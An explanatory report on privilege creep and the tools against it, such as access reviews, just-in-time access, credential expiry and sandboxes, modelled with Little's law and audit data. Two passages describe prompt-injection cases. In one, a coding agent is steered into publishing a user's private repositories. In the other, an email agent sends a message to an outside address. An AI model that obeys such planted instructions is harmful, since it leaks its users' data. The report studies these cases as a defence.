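# Access reviews, just-in-time access and credential expiry as checks on the build-up of privileges

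## What builds up, and which tools remove it?

Organisations give people and programs access to files, databases and other systems whenever they need it, but seldom take it back afterwards. Security specialists call this build-up "privilege creep". The usual tools against it are access reviews, just-in-time access, credentials that expire and disposable sandboxes. Companies adopted most of these tools for employees and ordinary software, and are now turning to them for AI agents, programs in which a language model picks the actions and other software carries them out.

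### An employee and an agent

Suppose a company hires an accounts clerk and lets her approve invoices. Approving invoices is a permission, which Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) define in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* as an authorised operation on a resource. Her manager's decision to let her do it is a grant, and a single grant can confer many permissions. The password she types to use those permissions is a credential.

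Two years later she moves to purchasing, where she creates supplier records, and after that to sales, where she edits customer accounts. With each move, somebody makes sure she gets new access, because she can't start work without it. Nobody has an equally pressing reason to remove her old access. By her third job, without any manager having decided that she should, she can create a supplier in one system and approve that supplier's invoices in another, which is enough to pay a company that doesn't exist.

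All of this is standing access, because she holds it even at night, on holiday and in months when she has no task that requires it. The invoice and supplier permissions are also excess access, since she doesn't need them for her current job. The sales permissions are standing but not excess. Access can also be excess from the first day if the original grant was too wide.

An AI agent can gather in three days the access that the clerk gathered over three jobs. The company connects it to the complaints system on Monday to sort tickets, to the email server on Tuesday to answer them, and to the billing database on Wednesday to check a refund. If every connection stays open, the agent can still use all three systems after those tasks are done. The agent's account is called a non-human identity, a term for any account or credential that belongs to a program, a service or an AI agent.

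Parkinson and colleagues examine a real configuration of this kind, a coding assistant connected to GitHub, the website where programmers store code in project folders called repositories. An older type of access token with the usual broad setting lets the assistant use about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every repository the user can reach. Summarizing the open issues in a single repository would require only two tools, both limited to reading that repository. The surplus is dangerous because agents read text that strangers wrote. In one reported attack, a malicious instruction planted in a public repository steered an agent into reading its user's private repositories and publishing them. A token limited to reading the one repository would have stopped this. But a broad token is more convenient, because the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires writing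 code, and the one after that might involve another repository.

### Least privilege, and why organisations give out more

Specialists judge the build-up of privileges, and the tools that remove it, by the principle of least privilege. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a tutorial paper by Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), gave the principle that name and said that every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The principle is mainly meant to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves investigators with fewer programs to audit when a question arises about misuse of a privilege.

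The same paper contains a good explanation of why organisations break the rule. If a faulty protection mechanism wrongly refuses access, somebody notices quickly, but if it wrongly allows access, the failure may go unnoticed in normal use. Saltzer and Schroeder were discussing software design, but the asymmetry applies just as well to the people who run the software. Someone who lacks a permission has to stop work and calls the administrator, while an extra permission interrupts nobody. Shen, Shan and Zhou (2023), in *Multiview*, describe how the administrator who receives that call must fix the problem quickly without granting too much access. They note that a fix that grants too much may be discovered only after an attacker has exploited it.

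It is also hard to know what access each person needs. Schneier on Security's *Is Perfect Access Control Possible?* (2009) cites a business group of 3,000 people that made 1,000 role changes in three months. At that rate, the average employee changes roles more than once a year. Often nobody knows what information a job requires until someone needs it. It also takes less effort to give someone access to a whole filing cabinet or database than to pick out the right folders.

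So most companies settled for something coarser than the 1975 rule. They attach permissions to a role, such as "accounts clerk", and give everyone in the role the same set. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), they did so because nobody could change a person's permissions for every task. The paper argues that this obstacle doesn't apply to agents, because an agent's task arrives as machine-readable text, and software can work out the matching permissions as it assigns the work.

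Extra access becomes harmful when somebody steals the account. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) gives the example of a breach at Microsoft, in which the attacker got in through an old test account. The account had no part in the company's live systems, but it had accumulated elevated privileges over the years. The attacker used them to create malicious applications and gain further privileges.

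### How much access goes unused

Microsoft's reports show that most granted permissions go unused. The *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, based on risk assessments at more than 150 organisations, found that over 90% of identities (the accounts of people and programs) used less than 5% of their permissions. After more than 500 assessments, the *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* found that 1% of granted permissions were in use. More than 60% of identities had used none of their permissions in the previous 90 days. Programs' accounts outnumbered people's by ten to one, and over 80% of the programs' accounts were inactive. The *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report*, using data from 2023, put the share of permissions in use at 2% and classed half of all permissions as high-risk.

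These figures cannot be read as a trend, because the 2021 report counted identities and the 2023 report counted permissions. The 2024 report gave a figure of 51,000 permissions granted to 209 million identities, which can only be a count of different kinds of permission, so the step from 1% to 2% is not evidence of improvement. The data are also at least three years old. They come from organisations that Microsoft assessed or that used its products, and all three reports promote Microsoft's own security tools.

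The newer *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), which Oso produced with the data-security firm Cyera, covers 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions in workplace applications, or about 1,500 permissions per worker. Over 90 days the workers used 4% of them. Oso, too, has a commercial interest, since it sells permission controls for AI agents, but its breakdown is informative. In most applications only 4 workers in 100 did anything, and the active workers used 17% of their permissions. Many of the unused permissions therefore seem to belong to unused accounts, and closing those should disrupt less work than removing permissions from active ones.

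Oso counts an action on a type of record as one permission, so a worker who opens a single document out of the thousand she can read has used that permission in full. This method misses access to records that workers never open. Oso measures that separately and found that workers opened 9% of the sensitive records they could reach.

At least one figure for programs comes from outside the industry. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2022 academic study by Koishybayev and others, which found that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows (scripts that build and test code automatically) had more privileges than they needed. That study measured need, whereas Microsoft and Oso measured use, and people can need access they rarely use. An engineer who is allowed to restore a crashed database may go 90 days without having to, and an accountant closes the books once a year. Most granted access goes unused in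 any three-month period, but some of it is still needed, and we can't tell how much from the vendors' figures.

### The four tools

An access review, also called certification or recertification, is a periodic check in which a person looks at each existing grant and keeps or revokes it. *Optimizing Access Recertifications* (Gupta, 2025) describes a cycle in which the organisation chooses which users and permissions to cover, reviewers decide on each grant, administrators remove the rejected ones, someone documents the result for the auditors, and the organisation adjusts the next round. The reviewer is usually the employee's manager, but for a sensitive permission or a complicated system it may be the person responsible for it. The paper suggests quarterly reviews for administrator accounts and financial systems, half-yearly reviews for moderate risks and yearly reviews for the rest, plus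 an extra review whenever someone changes jobs. The clerk's invoice permissions would come up at the first review after her move, and her new manager, who may never have seen the invoice system, would decide whether she keeps them. The share of excess grants that one review removes is its catch rate.

With just-in-time access, the holder has few or no permissions by default and requests one when a task calls for it. Once a rule or a person approves the request, the system grants the permission, then removes it when the task or the allotted time is over. If the clerk had to cover for a former colleague one afternoon, she could approve invoices for that afternoon only. For AI agents, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes standing permissions for routine tasks that do little harm and are easy to reverse. For sensitive systems, it proposes just-in-time access that lasts only as long as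 the task and, where appropriate, requires a human's approval.

An expiring credential stops working at a set time unless its holder renews it, and a narrowly scoped one allows access only to certain resources or actions. GitHub, for instance, lets an application obtain tokens that last one hour and cover only named repositories and permissions, as Parkinson and colleagues note. A static credential, such as an ordinary password or access key, works until somebody cancels it. InfoQ (2026) reports a survey by the access-management vendor Teleport in which 67% of organisations still used static credentials for AI. However, a credential can expire while the grant behind it remains in force. Unless the grant also has an end date, an application whose token has expired can request another, and the rightful holder keeps the same privileges.

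A disposable sandbox is an isolated computing environment that an organisation creates for one task and deletes afterwards. It has its own files and programs, and the operator can restrict its outside connections. An agent may install software, download data and save passwords to disk there, and deleting the sandbox removes all of it without anyone having to list what was there. Deletion doesn't remove anything outside the sandbox, such as an account the agent obtained on another system during the task.

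### What happens if nobody acts

These tools differ most in what happens when people forget about them. If a reviewer is on leave or a review never takes place, every grant stays as it was, because someone has to decide to remove it. Under just-in-time access, expiry and automatic sandbox deletion, access ends when the timer runs out unless someone acts to keep it. People are therefore more likely to notice a forgotten renewal, which locks out someone who needs access and will soon complain, than the excess access left by a forgotten review. Such complaints are a useful signal, but they also create pressure to make renewal automatic, which brings back standing access.

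In a small experiment, granting capabilities on demand reduced an agent's surplus access before use but not after it. *CreepScope* (2026) replayed 12 scripted agent workflows and counted the capabilities the agent could reach but did not need at each step. One unneeded capability available for one step counted as one surplus capability-step. When the agent received everything for its task at the start, it averaged 26 surplus capability-steps. When it received each capability on demand and never gave it back, it averaged 13. All 13 were left over from finished work, and the agent that received everything at the start had the same 13 leftovers.

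With leases that ended after each step, the count was zero. The setup guaranteed this result because the replay supplied the exact point at which each capability was last needed, which a real system would have to estimate. But the comparison does show that just-in-time access requires withdrawing privileges as well as granting them on demand. An organisation that automates requests but omits withdrawal will still accumulate privileges, only a little later.

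Writers on AI safety worry about the same build-up on a larger scale. If many agents each keep a little of the access they gain and rarely lose any, their total access can keep growing without any agent planning it. Checking permissions one at a time may miss this, because permissions that look harmless individually can create a risk in combination, as *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) argues. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) lists limiting aggregated authority among the main unsolved problems of agent security. The proposed remedy is a combination of reviews, just-in-time access, expiry and sandboxes, at least for power that depends on a permission somebody can withdraw.

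## When does removal keep pace with new access?

Whether these tools keep excess access in check depends on how fast it appears and how fast they remove it. A small model makes this relationship exact, using numbers invented for easy arithmetic.

### Reviews at fixed intervals

Suppose a company gains *a* = 10 excess grants per day, because people change jobs, projects end or somebody granted too much in the first place. The company reviews all its grants every *T* = 90 days, and each review removes any given excess grant with probability *p*, the catch rate.

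A grant can become excess on any day between two reviews, so on average it waits half an interval, or 45 days, for its first review. The textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* gives the same result for machine faults that only an inspection reveals. If the reviewers miss the grant, it waits a full interval for the next review. Catching it takes 1/p reviews on average, just as it takes six rolls on average to throw a six. The first of those reviews comes after T/2 days and the other 1/p − 1 reviews each add T days, so the average excess grant lasts

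T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2) days.

With a catch rate of 0.5, that is 135 days. With a catch rate of 0.05, it is 1,755 days, or almost five years.

Engineers reason in the same way about backup equipment, such as a standby pump in a nuclear plant, which can fail without anyone noticing. Berrade, Scarf and Cavalcante, in *Some insights into the effect of maintenance quality for a protection system*, model inspections that miss some failures and also raise false alarms. They find that inspecting more often can make a system less reliable if a false alarm leads someone to swap a good part for a bad one. Access reviewers make a similar mistake when they revoke access that somebody needs, and this report's model leaves out the harm this does.

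To get from the lifetime of a grant to the number of excess grants, we need Little's law, a theorem about queues. The average number of items in a system equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each one stays. Little (2011), in *Little’s Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, gives a simple reason: a customer standing in line adds one to the count and, at the same time, accumulates minutes of waiting. The same goes for grants. Over 1,000 days, 10,000 new excess grants appear, and if each lasts 135 days they add up to 1.35 million grant-days. Spread over the 1,000 days, that makes 1,350 excess grants at any one time, ignoring the few that straddle the start or end of the period. In general,

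stock of excess grants = aT(1/p − 1/2).

At a catch rate of 0.05, the stock of excess grants is 17,550. Even perfect reviewers would leave an average of 450, because excess grants accumulate between reviews.

Little's law holds whatever order the items leave in, and it applies to each class of item separately, so a company could use it for administrator grants alone. Auditors can also use it to calculate how long excess grants last on average. If they find 1,350 excess grants and know that 10 new ones appear each day, the average is 135 days, and they don't have to find out how old any of them are.

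A company can reduce its stock of excess grants by reviewing more often or more carefully. At a catch rate of 0.05, halving the interval cuts the stock from 17,550 to 8,775, and doubling the catch rate cuts it to 8,550. At a catch rate of 0.5, halving the interval leaves 675 excess grants, while doubling the catch rate leaves 450. Doubling the catch rate always reduces the stock slightly more, but it may be much harder than scheduling more reviews. However, reviewing twice as often roughly doubles the reviewers' work, which may make them less careful.

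All these figures are long-run averages, and a company with a low catch rate may take a long time to reach them. A company that starts with no excess access passes 90% of its long-run level by the fourth quarterly review if the catch rate is 0.5. If the catch rate is 0.05, that takes 45 reviews, or about 11 years. Excess access that has grown every year for a decade may therefore still be approaching a stable but very high level.

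### Expiry and renewal

Expiring credentials obey the same formula. Suppose a credential lasts L days and its holder stops needing it partway through. On average, half a term is left. At the end of the term, the credential either lapses or is good for another L days because someone, or some program, renews it. Let r be the chance that an unneeded credential gets renewed. The chance that it lapses is then 1 − r, which takes the place of the catch rate, and the credential outlives its purpose by an average of

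L(1/(1 − r) − 1/2) days.

A short credential term does not guarantee short access, because the credential may be renewed after the need for it ends. A one-hour credential that nobody renews without need lasts, on average, half an hour too long. If r is 0.999, it lasts 999.5 hours too long, or about 42 days. A 30-day credential with an r of 0.1 lasts about 18 days too long.

Expiry by default goes back to work on distributed systems, in which many computers share data over a network. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) dealt with workstations that keep local copies of files from a central server. To keep the copies correct, the server asks each workstation for approval before changing a file, but a crashed workstation can't reply. Gray and Cheriton's solution was the lease, which gives its holder "specified rights over property for a limited period of time". If a workstation with a 10-second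 lease disappears, the server waits for the lease to run out and then changes the file. Gray and Cheriton named and analysed the method, but they acknowledged that earlier directory services, including the internet's domain name system, had similar time limits.

A shorter lease frees the server sooner when a workstation fails, but it has to be renewed more often. Gray and Cheriton calculated this trade-off with measurements from a real file system. A 10-second lease cut the traffic needed to keep copies correct to a tenth of what it would be with no lease. Total server traffic was within 5% of what it would be if leases never ended, so frequent renewal added little traffic, at least in a system where computers did the renewing.

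The same paper describes a drawback of easy renewal. A workstation can avoid delays by renewing its leases before they expire, but an idle workstation then keeps renewing leases on files that nobody is using. In the model, this means that r is close to 1. The lease still ends access for a machine that crashes and stops renewing, but not for a working machine that no longer needs the files.

Parkinson and colleagues propose leasing permissions to AI agents, with shorter leases for more powerful permissions. In their example, an agent may hold read permission for up to 60 minutes and write permission for up to 20. If the agent receives no new grants, it returns to its basic permissions once its longest lease has ended and the revocation has reached every system.

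### When reviewers can't get through the list

In the model, the stock always settles at some level when review dates are fixed, because reviewers get through the whole list however long it is. Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* that an organisation might not finish one review before the next is due.

Suppose instead that the reviewers make C decisions a day and pick grants at random from a list of N needed grants and E excess ones. A fraction E/(N + E) of their decisions concern excess grants, and they catch a share p of those, so they remove pCE/(N + E) excess grants a day. The stock is stable when this equals a, the number of new ones. Solving for E gives

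E = aN/(pC − a).

Take a company with 10,000 needed grants, 200 decisions a day and a catch rate of 0.5:

| New excess grants per day | Stable stock of excess grants | Average time an excess grant lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,111 | 111 days |
| 50 | 10,000 | 200 days |
| 90 | 90,000 | 1,000 days |
| 100 | none | keeps rising |

The stock of excess grants rises so steeply because reviewers spend most of their time on needed grants unless most of the list is excess. To remove 90 excess grants a day at a catch rate of 0.5, they have to review 180 a day. They make only 200 decisions a day, so they reach 180 only when nine-tenths of the list is excess.

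Reviewers could remove at most pC, or 100, excess grants a day, and only if every grant they looked at were excess. Because the list always includes some needed grants, they could not keep up with 100 new excess grants a day. Starting from zero, the stock of excess grants would reach about 18,800 after one year and 76,000 after ten, growing more slowly over time but never stopping. At 150 new excess grants a day, the stock would grow by at least 50 a day indefinitely.

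Queueing theory has the same pattern. If ρ is the share of the maximum removal rate that new grants use up, a/(pC), the stock equals N × ρ/(1 − ρ). In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) derive the same factor, ρ/(1 − ρ), for waiting times when people have to check work drafted by AI. In the example, raising ρ from 10% to 50% adds about 8,900 excess grants, and raising it from 50% to 90% adds 80,000. A company that has coped with one increase in new access may therefore not cope as well with the next.

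Instead of choosing grants at random, reviewers could use software that puts long-unused ones at the top of the list. If that made an excess grant five times as likely to come up as a needed one, the stock at 90 new grants a day would fall from 90,000 to 18,000. Going through the list in strict rotation would cut the stock by a quarter in this example. But neither method raises the limit of 100 a day, which would take more decisions or a higher catch rate.

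### Where the assumptions fail

The formulas treat every review as an independent chance to catch a grant. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) makes the same simplification for inspectors searching for hidden computing sites. If one visit finds a site with probability d, two visits both miss it with probability (1 − d)². But a reviewer who approves a grant because nobody can tell what its name means will probably approve it next time for the same reason. Statisticians allow for this when they study inspections for physical flaws. According to *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* (2026), having four inspectors check the same 100 flaws does not give the same amount of information as having one inspector check 400 different flaws.

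Many more excess grants can build up when some are harder to spot than others, even if the average catch rate stays the same. Suppose half of all new excess grants are easy to spot, with a catch rate of 0.95, and the other half are hard, with a catch rate of 0.05. The average is still 0.5, but quarterly reviews now leave about 9,000 excess grants, nearly all of them hard to spot, compared with 1,350 under a uniform catch rate of 0.5. If the company tested its reviewers by planting unneeded grants, half easy and half hard to spot, they would catch half. In a normal review, they would remove only about a tenth of the excess grants on the list, because earlier reviews had already removed most of the easy ones.

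If reviewers never catch certain grants, the stock of unneeded grants never levels off. In an experiment by Baumer and colleagues, one participant approved everything, and any grant that always went to such a reviewer would stay forever. Automatic renewal causes the same problem with expiry. If one in ten unneeded credentials belongs to a program that always renews it, the company gains one a day that never expires, however quickly the other nine lapse.

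The catch rate may also fall as the list grows. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, reviewers weigh the time spent checking against the delay to everything else in the queue. When the queue is long, their best response is to let more low- and medium-risk drafts through unchecked and to look less closely at the rest. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites research on patent examiners that provides some evidence for this. Examiners whose promotions left them less time per application searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

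In the example with 50 new excess grants a day, a drop in the catch rate from 0.5 to 0.3 would raise the stable stock from 10,000 to 50,000. At 0.25 there would be no stable level. A longer list leaves less time per decision, which can lower the catch rate and make the list longer still. Little describes a similar collapse in a load test of a computer server. The queue grew gradually until requests reached about 18 a second, then rose sharply. He interprets this as the server slowing down because it had to keep track of a long queue.

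The number of new excess grants won't stay constant either, especially if a company keeps adding AI agents. Naito shows that when a review load grows by a fixed percentage each year and capacity grows only by a fixed amount, the load eventually overtakes capacity. Suppose new excess grants start at 50 a day, against a limit of 100, and grow by 30% a year. They reach the limit after 2.6 years. Doubling the number of reviewers at the start would delay this by another 2.6 years. Halving the growth rate to 15% instead would mean the limit is reached after about five years. Naito's paper is theoretical and concerns patent applications, court filings and peer review, but the arithmetic also applies to access. Hiring can keep up indefinitely only if it increases capacity by at least the same percentage as the load grows.

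### A count of grants is not a measure of harm

The model counts every excess grant equally, although a leftover permission to read the canteen menu matters less than one to delete the customer database. A more general form of Little's law allows for this by weighting each item, for example by the cost of keeping it for a day. For AI agents, Parkinson and colleagues suggest weights of 1 for permission to read, 3 for permission to write and 9 for permission to change settings or other people's access.

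When grants are weighted by risk, their number and their total risk can move in opposite directions. Suppose nine of the ten new excess grants each day allow only reading and the tenth gives administrator rights. Quarterly reviews with a catch rate of 0.5 leave 1,215 reading grants and 135 administrator grants, for a weighted total of 2,430. The company then starts reviewing administrator grants every 30 days, with a catch rate of 0.9. This leaves reviewers less time for reading grants, so the catch rate for those falls to 0.4. The company now has 1,620 reading grants and about 18 administrator grants. The count has risen by a fifth, from 1,350 to 1,638, but the weighted total has fallen by more than a quarter, to about 1,785.

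The weights are judgements, and Parkinson and colleagues say that theirs don't estimate losses. Adding up weights also misses dangerous combinations, such as the accounts clerk's ability to both create a supplier and approve its invoices. It also treats harm as proportional to how long access lasts, although an intruder can copy a confidential file in seconds. Halving the life of an excess grant may therefore reduce the expected damage by much less than half, particularly if attackers find it quickly.

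A single leftover permission can be enough for an attack to succeed. *CreepScope* includes a test in which a small language model handled email and, after sending an approved message, read a planted instruction to send another to an outside address. The agent sent the second message in all nine attacked runs where it still had permission to send, and in none of the three where the permission had ended with the approved message. It completed the legitimate work in every run, even when the permission was withdrawn. The test covered only one simulated task and one model.

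A count also depends on the day it is taken. In *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities*, Parisel (2026) gives the example of a program's account that has only the Reader role at the time of the audit but previously held Owner, a far more powerful role. He argues that the auditor should score it as an Owner. In a large organisation's Azure cloud, he found recurring cycles in which accounts moved from one set of permissions to another in one step but could return only through other sets. An auditor who checks a single day's list would miss these cycles.

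## How much access do periodic reviews remove?

A company needs to know its catch rate to use these formulas, but hardly any have measured it. The available figures suggest that a single review may remove only about 5% of excess grants. But that estimate combines one company's records with experts' guesses about other companies.

### From the list to the evidence

Companies usually run access reviews as campaigns, in which many reviewers each check a share of the grants. Someone first has to compile the list of grants by exporting accounts and permissions from every application and matching them with personnel records. Reviewers can then see, for example, that the accounts clerk may approve invoices, instead of seeing an account number and a technical code.

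After reviewers make their decisions and administrators withdraw the rejected permissions in each application, the company files evidence for its auditors. The auditors may ask for the query that produced the list of accounts, the decision on each account and proof that the rejected access is gone. They ask for the query because a wrong filter can leave out a whole class of accounts, whose permissions then go unreviewed.

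Many companies hold reviews because a rule or an auditor requires them. Baumer and colleagues name two US laws, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on financial reporting and HIPAA on health data protection, and two sets of banking rules, Basel III and Germany's MaRisk. Groll (2025), in *Sustainable Compliance in Identity and Access Management*, adds ISO 27002, an international security standard, and the EU's data protection regulation.

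The usual requirement is one review a year, according to Baumer and colleagues. Some organisations hold one every quarter, in case too few reviewers take part in any single round. US federal agencies must follow SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, as well as their departments' own policies. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) requires access reviews at least once a year and immediately after a change of duties, according to its inspector general's report *USCIS Should Improve Controls to Restrict Unauthorized Access* (2022).

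### What 855 reviewers decided

Groll, Kern and colleagues (2021) obtained a rare full record of a real access review campaign. Their paper, *Monitoring Access Reviews by Crowd Labelling*, reprinted in Groll's thesis, reports that 855 reviewers had to decide on 71,464 grants in a quarterly review at a European company with more than 15,000 employees. These grants gave 10,891 employees access to 13 applications.

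| Outcome | Grants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 67,116 | 93.9% |
| Revoked | 887 | 1.2% |
| No decision | 3,461 | 4.8% |

The average reviewer had 84 grants to check and revoked about one. Reviewers revoked one grant for every 77 decisions they made. They left four times as many grants undecided as they revoked, which Groll and colleagues attribute to causes such as sick reviewers and technical problems. Undecided grants stayed in place until at least the next quarter unless the company had a rule for revoking them.

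Reviewers revoked 1.1% of the grants in one large application, which accounted for half of all the grants, and 1.4% in the other 12 applications combined. One unusual application therefore can't explain the low share of revocations.

Even careful reviewers might have revoked only 1.2% of grants if nearly all the grants were needed, and Groll and colleagues say that most grants are correct. But reviewers did make some mistakes. The researchers' software flagged 33 approvals in the large application as suspicious, and experts confirmed that 30 were wrong. Because the researchers had set the software to flag only a few cases, these results don't show how many approvals were wrong in total.

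### From revocations to a catch rate

We can't calculate the catch rate because nobody established how many of the 71,464 grants were excessive. The nearest substitute comes from Baumer and colleagues, who asked ten specialists in Germany what share of grants is excessive in medium-sized and large organisations. The average answer was 22.8%, with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points.

If 22.8% of the European company's grants were excess and reviewers revoked 1.2% of all grants, they caught at most 1 in 19 excess grants, or about 5%. At that rate, an excess grant would last an average of 18.5 quarters, or about 4.6 years, according to the formula from the previous section.

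This is only an illustration, because the result depends heavily on the experts' guess. The table below keeps the 1.2% fixed and varies the share of grants that are excess. The third and fifth rows use shares one standard deviation below and above the experts' average.

| Share of grants that are excess | Catch rate | Average time an excess grant lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | 50% | 4.5 months |
| 5% | 24% | 11 months |
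| 16.4% | 7% | 3.3 years |
| 22.8% | 5% | 4.6 years |
| 29.2% | 4% | 6 years |

The company may have had less excess access than the experts' figure suggests, because it was already reviewing its grants every quarter, which many organisations don't do. Baumer and colleagues also found their experts through personal and professional contacts, and six of the ten were consultants, who may mostly see organisations that need help. But even if only 5% of the company's grants were excess, its reviewers still missed three out of four of those.

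The calculation also assumes that reviewers revoked only access that people did not need and that administrators carried out all 887 decisions. If either assumption is wrong, the true catch rate was lower.

The average survival time of 4.6 years is misleading if reviewers repeat the same mistakes every quarter. Some excess grants then disappear at the first review and others stay indefinitely, so few last close to 4.6 years. The formula also leaves out every way a grant can end other than a review. With yearly reviews and the same catch rate, it gives an average of 18.5 years, but by then many of the employees would have left and the company should have closed their accounts.

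The two studies also aren't fully independent, because both have authors who worked at Nexis, a company whose software runs access reviews. That doesn't make the figures wrong, but a company that sells better reviews has an interest in showing that ordinary ones work badly. An independent team could settle the matter by taking a random sample of grants just before a review, working out which ones people needed, and then checking which ones the reviewers removed.

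### Failures before and after the decision

The catch rate depends on more than the reviewers' judgement. Suppose the list includes 90% of a company's excess grants, reviewers get to 95% of those, they recognise half of the ones they look at, and administrators carry out 90% of the revocations. The review then removes 38% of the excess grants. Public audits contain many examples of failures before and after the reviewer's decision.

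The DHS inspector general found 599 people at USCIS, the agency that processes US immigration applications, with privileged accounts that nobody had reviewed in the past year. These accounts let their holders maintain servers and perform security functions. Of the 599 people, 143 had gone at least nine years without a formal review. The agency's review software could handle ordinary accounts but not privileged ones, and the agency hadn't set up another procedure for those. The software also couldn't handle service accounts, which run automated tasks. Of 112 service accounts that the auditors tested, 84 had gone more than a year without a review. The inspector general has since closed the recommendation to fix these gaps.

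Auditors found similar gaps at US Customs and Border Protection (CBP). *DHS OIG Finds Deficiencies in CBP’s IT Access Control* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the agency couldn't identify all of its privileged accounts or show that required reviews had taken place, and that its access management system didn't cover every application. All of the agency's more than 76,000 network users could use a highly privileged service account. This let any of them change passwords, permissions and security settings, according to FedScoop's *CBP begins IT access control overhaul after watchdog finds vulnerabilities*. A manager who reviews employees one at a time could easily miss this kind of error, because no one stands out when everyone has the same permission. CBP blamed human error and difficulty tracking changes in access over time, among other things, and has revoked the excessive privileges the auditors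 identified.

Sometimes an organisation decides to remove access and the access stays anyway. The IRS, the US tax agency, has a data platform with records on more than 360 million individual taxpayers. The agency manages permission to use the platform in a separate system, which should notify the platform's team whenever somebody loses that permission. TIGTA's *The IRS Needs to Address Access Control Deficiencies* (2026), a report by the inspector general for tax administration, describes users who had lost their permission but could still get into the platform. The notifications were misconfigured, so the platform team never received them. Some of these users did log in, although the auditors found no unauthorised access to taxpayer records.

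The same audit found four accounts that were still open after at least 90 days without a login, though IRS rules require such accounts to be disabled. The platform team couldn't close them itself because the platform runs on the Treasury Department's cloud. The Treasury disables inactive accounts once a month, and removal takes another two weeks.

An organisation can also reinstate access it has revoked. GovTech Review's *State government agencies still struggling with securing user access* describes a 2024 audit in which an Australian state agency was found to have repeatedly revoked and reinstated one user's high-level access without the necessary approvals, although the user didn't need it. In the same audit, eight of 26 agencies failed to review user access effectively.

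### People who have left

The easiest excess access to recognise belongs to people who no longer work for the organisation. Organisations shouldn't wait for a review to remove it, and most have a separate procedure for departures. Yet audits regularly find such accounts still open:

- At USCIS, 98 of 297 people in a statistical sample still had network access more than 24 hours after leaving, and 48 of them had it for at least 22 days.
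- At Immigration and Customs Enforcement, 159 of 190 people still had access after their last day, and 25 of them had it at least 45 days later, according to Nextgov's *Cracks in ICE’s access controls increase agency cyber risk, watchdog finds* (2023).
- At FEMA, the disaster relief agency, DHS OIG's *FEMA Should Improve Controls to Restrict Unauthorized Access* (2023) found that 75% of the leavers' accounts it examined stayed active past the last workday.
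- At CBP, Jamison reports, the agency was slow to disable 20% of the sampled employees' accounts.

These percentages can't be used to rank the agencies, because the auditors used different deadlines. An account left open overnight is also a much smaller problem than one left open for 45 days.

In 83 of the 98 late cases in the USCIS audit, the service desk had received no notice of the departure, or a late or incorrect one. When it did receive proper notice, it generally closed accounts on time. Managers hadn't always reported departures, and the agency relied on an automatic control that disabled accounts after 30 days without use. FEMA also depended on automatic controls. HSToday reports that these backup controls eventually shut down 214 of the 263 accounts that FEMA had failed to deactivate promptly. They react to events like a change in pay status or an inactive identity card, so they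 work even if a manager forgets to report a departure.

People who change jobs within an organisation are harder to deal with, because they still need an account and some of their old access. USCIS had 864 such transfers in one year and didn't formally check whether the access of any of these employees still fitted their work. An internal review had identified the problem in 2017, but it was still unresolved in August 2022. At CBP, auditors who checked actual accounts found that 17% of transferred employees kept access they no longer needed. This figure can't be compared directly with the experts' 22.8%, which is a share of grants rather than people.

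None of these audits measured what share of excess access the reviews caught. Nearly all of them concern US federal agencies, and auditors may choose agencies where they expect trouble, so they are not a random sample of organisations. They do show that some excess access would remain even if reviewers judged better, because it never reaches a reviewer or because nobody carries out the decision to remove it.

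### What else reviews are good for

A review can be useful even if it revokes no access. It makes a particular person responsible for each grant, as Groll points out. If an employee later misuses a permission, investigators can find out who approved it and when. Baumer and colleagues add that organisations also use reviews to find missing permissions and improve the quality of their data.

Reviews might also deter people from collecting access. An employee may hesitate to ask for a permission that a manager will question in three months, and an employee who plans to misuse one may worry about drawing attention to it. But the effect is probably weak if people learn that reviewers rarely refuse anything. In the European campaign, reviewers approved 98.7% of the grants they decided on.

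Groll warns that careless reviews can create a false sense of security. A manager who has signed off on 84 grants, or an auditor who reads the completed list, may assume that all of them are justified. An old grant can look safer after the review even though nobody has learned anything new about it.

The best argument for reviews is that they back up other controls. The IRS team whose notifications failed also reviews the platform's accounts by hand every month. TIGTA reports that the team found the same users in its own account review and removed their access immediately. Reviews can also uncover orphaned accounts, whose owners have left the organisation. A review that catches only 5% of all excess grants might still catch most of these, because a manager can tell that someone has left without understanding their permissions.

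## Why do reviewers approve almost everything, and can better design change that?

Many of the approvals in the European campaign were correct, since employees need most of their access. But reviewers also approve grants they know little about, because approving takes less effort than checking whether the access is needed and rarely gets them into trouble.

### Why approval is the easy answer

In *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014) used interviews to identify five challenges in access reviews: scale, technical complexity, the frequency of reviews, human error and exceptional cases. Baumer and colleagues call technical complexity "lack of knowledge", which is how a reviewer experiences it.

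Reviewers lack knowledge because no one in a large organisation knows everything a review requires. A manager knows what an accounts clerk does but may not know what a particular permission allows, while the application's administrator knows what it allows but not what the clerk does. For *Maintain High-Quality Access Control Policies*, Kern, Baumer and colleagues interviewed specialists who manage access at companies including a bank, an insurer and a retailer. Some permissions there were named only by numbers, and reviewers sometimes had no one to ask about them.

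Groll and colleagues describe a case from the European campaign in which two employees had left the company within the past month. Their manager knew this and marked their permissions for removal, but nobody had told the system administrator who reviewed four of their other permissions. The administrator approved all four.

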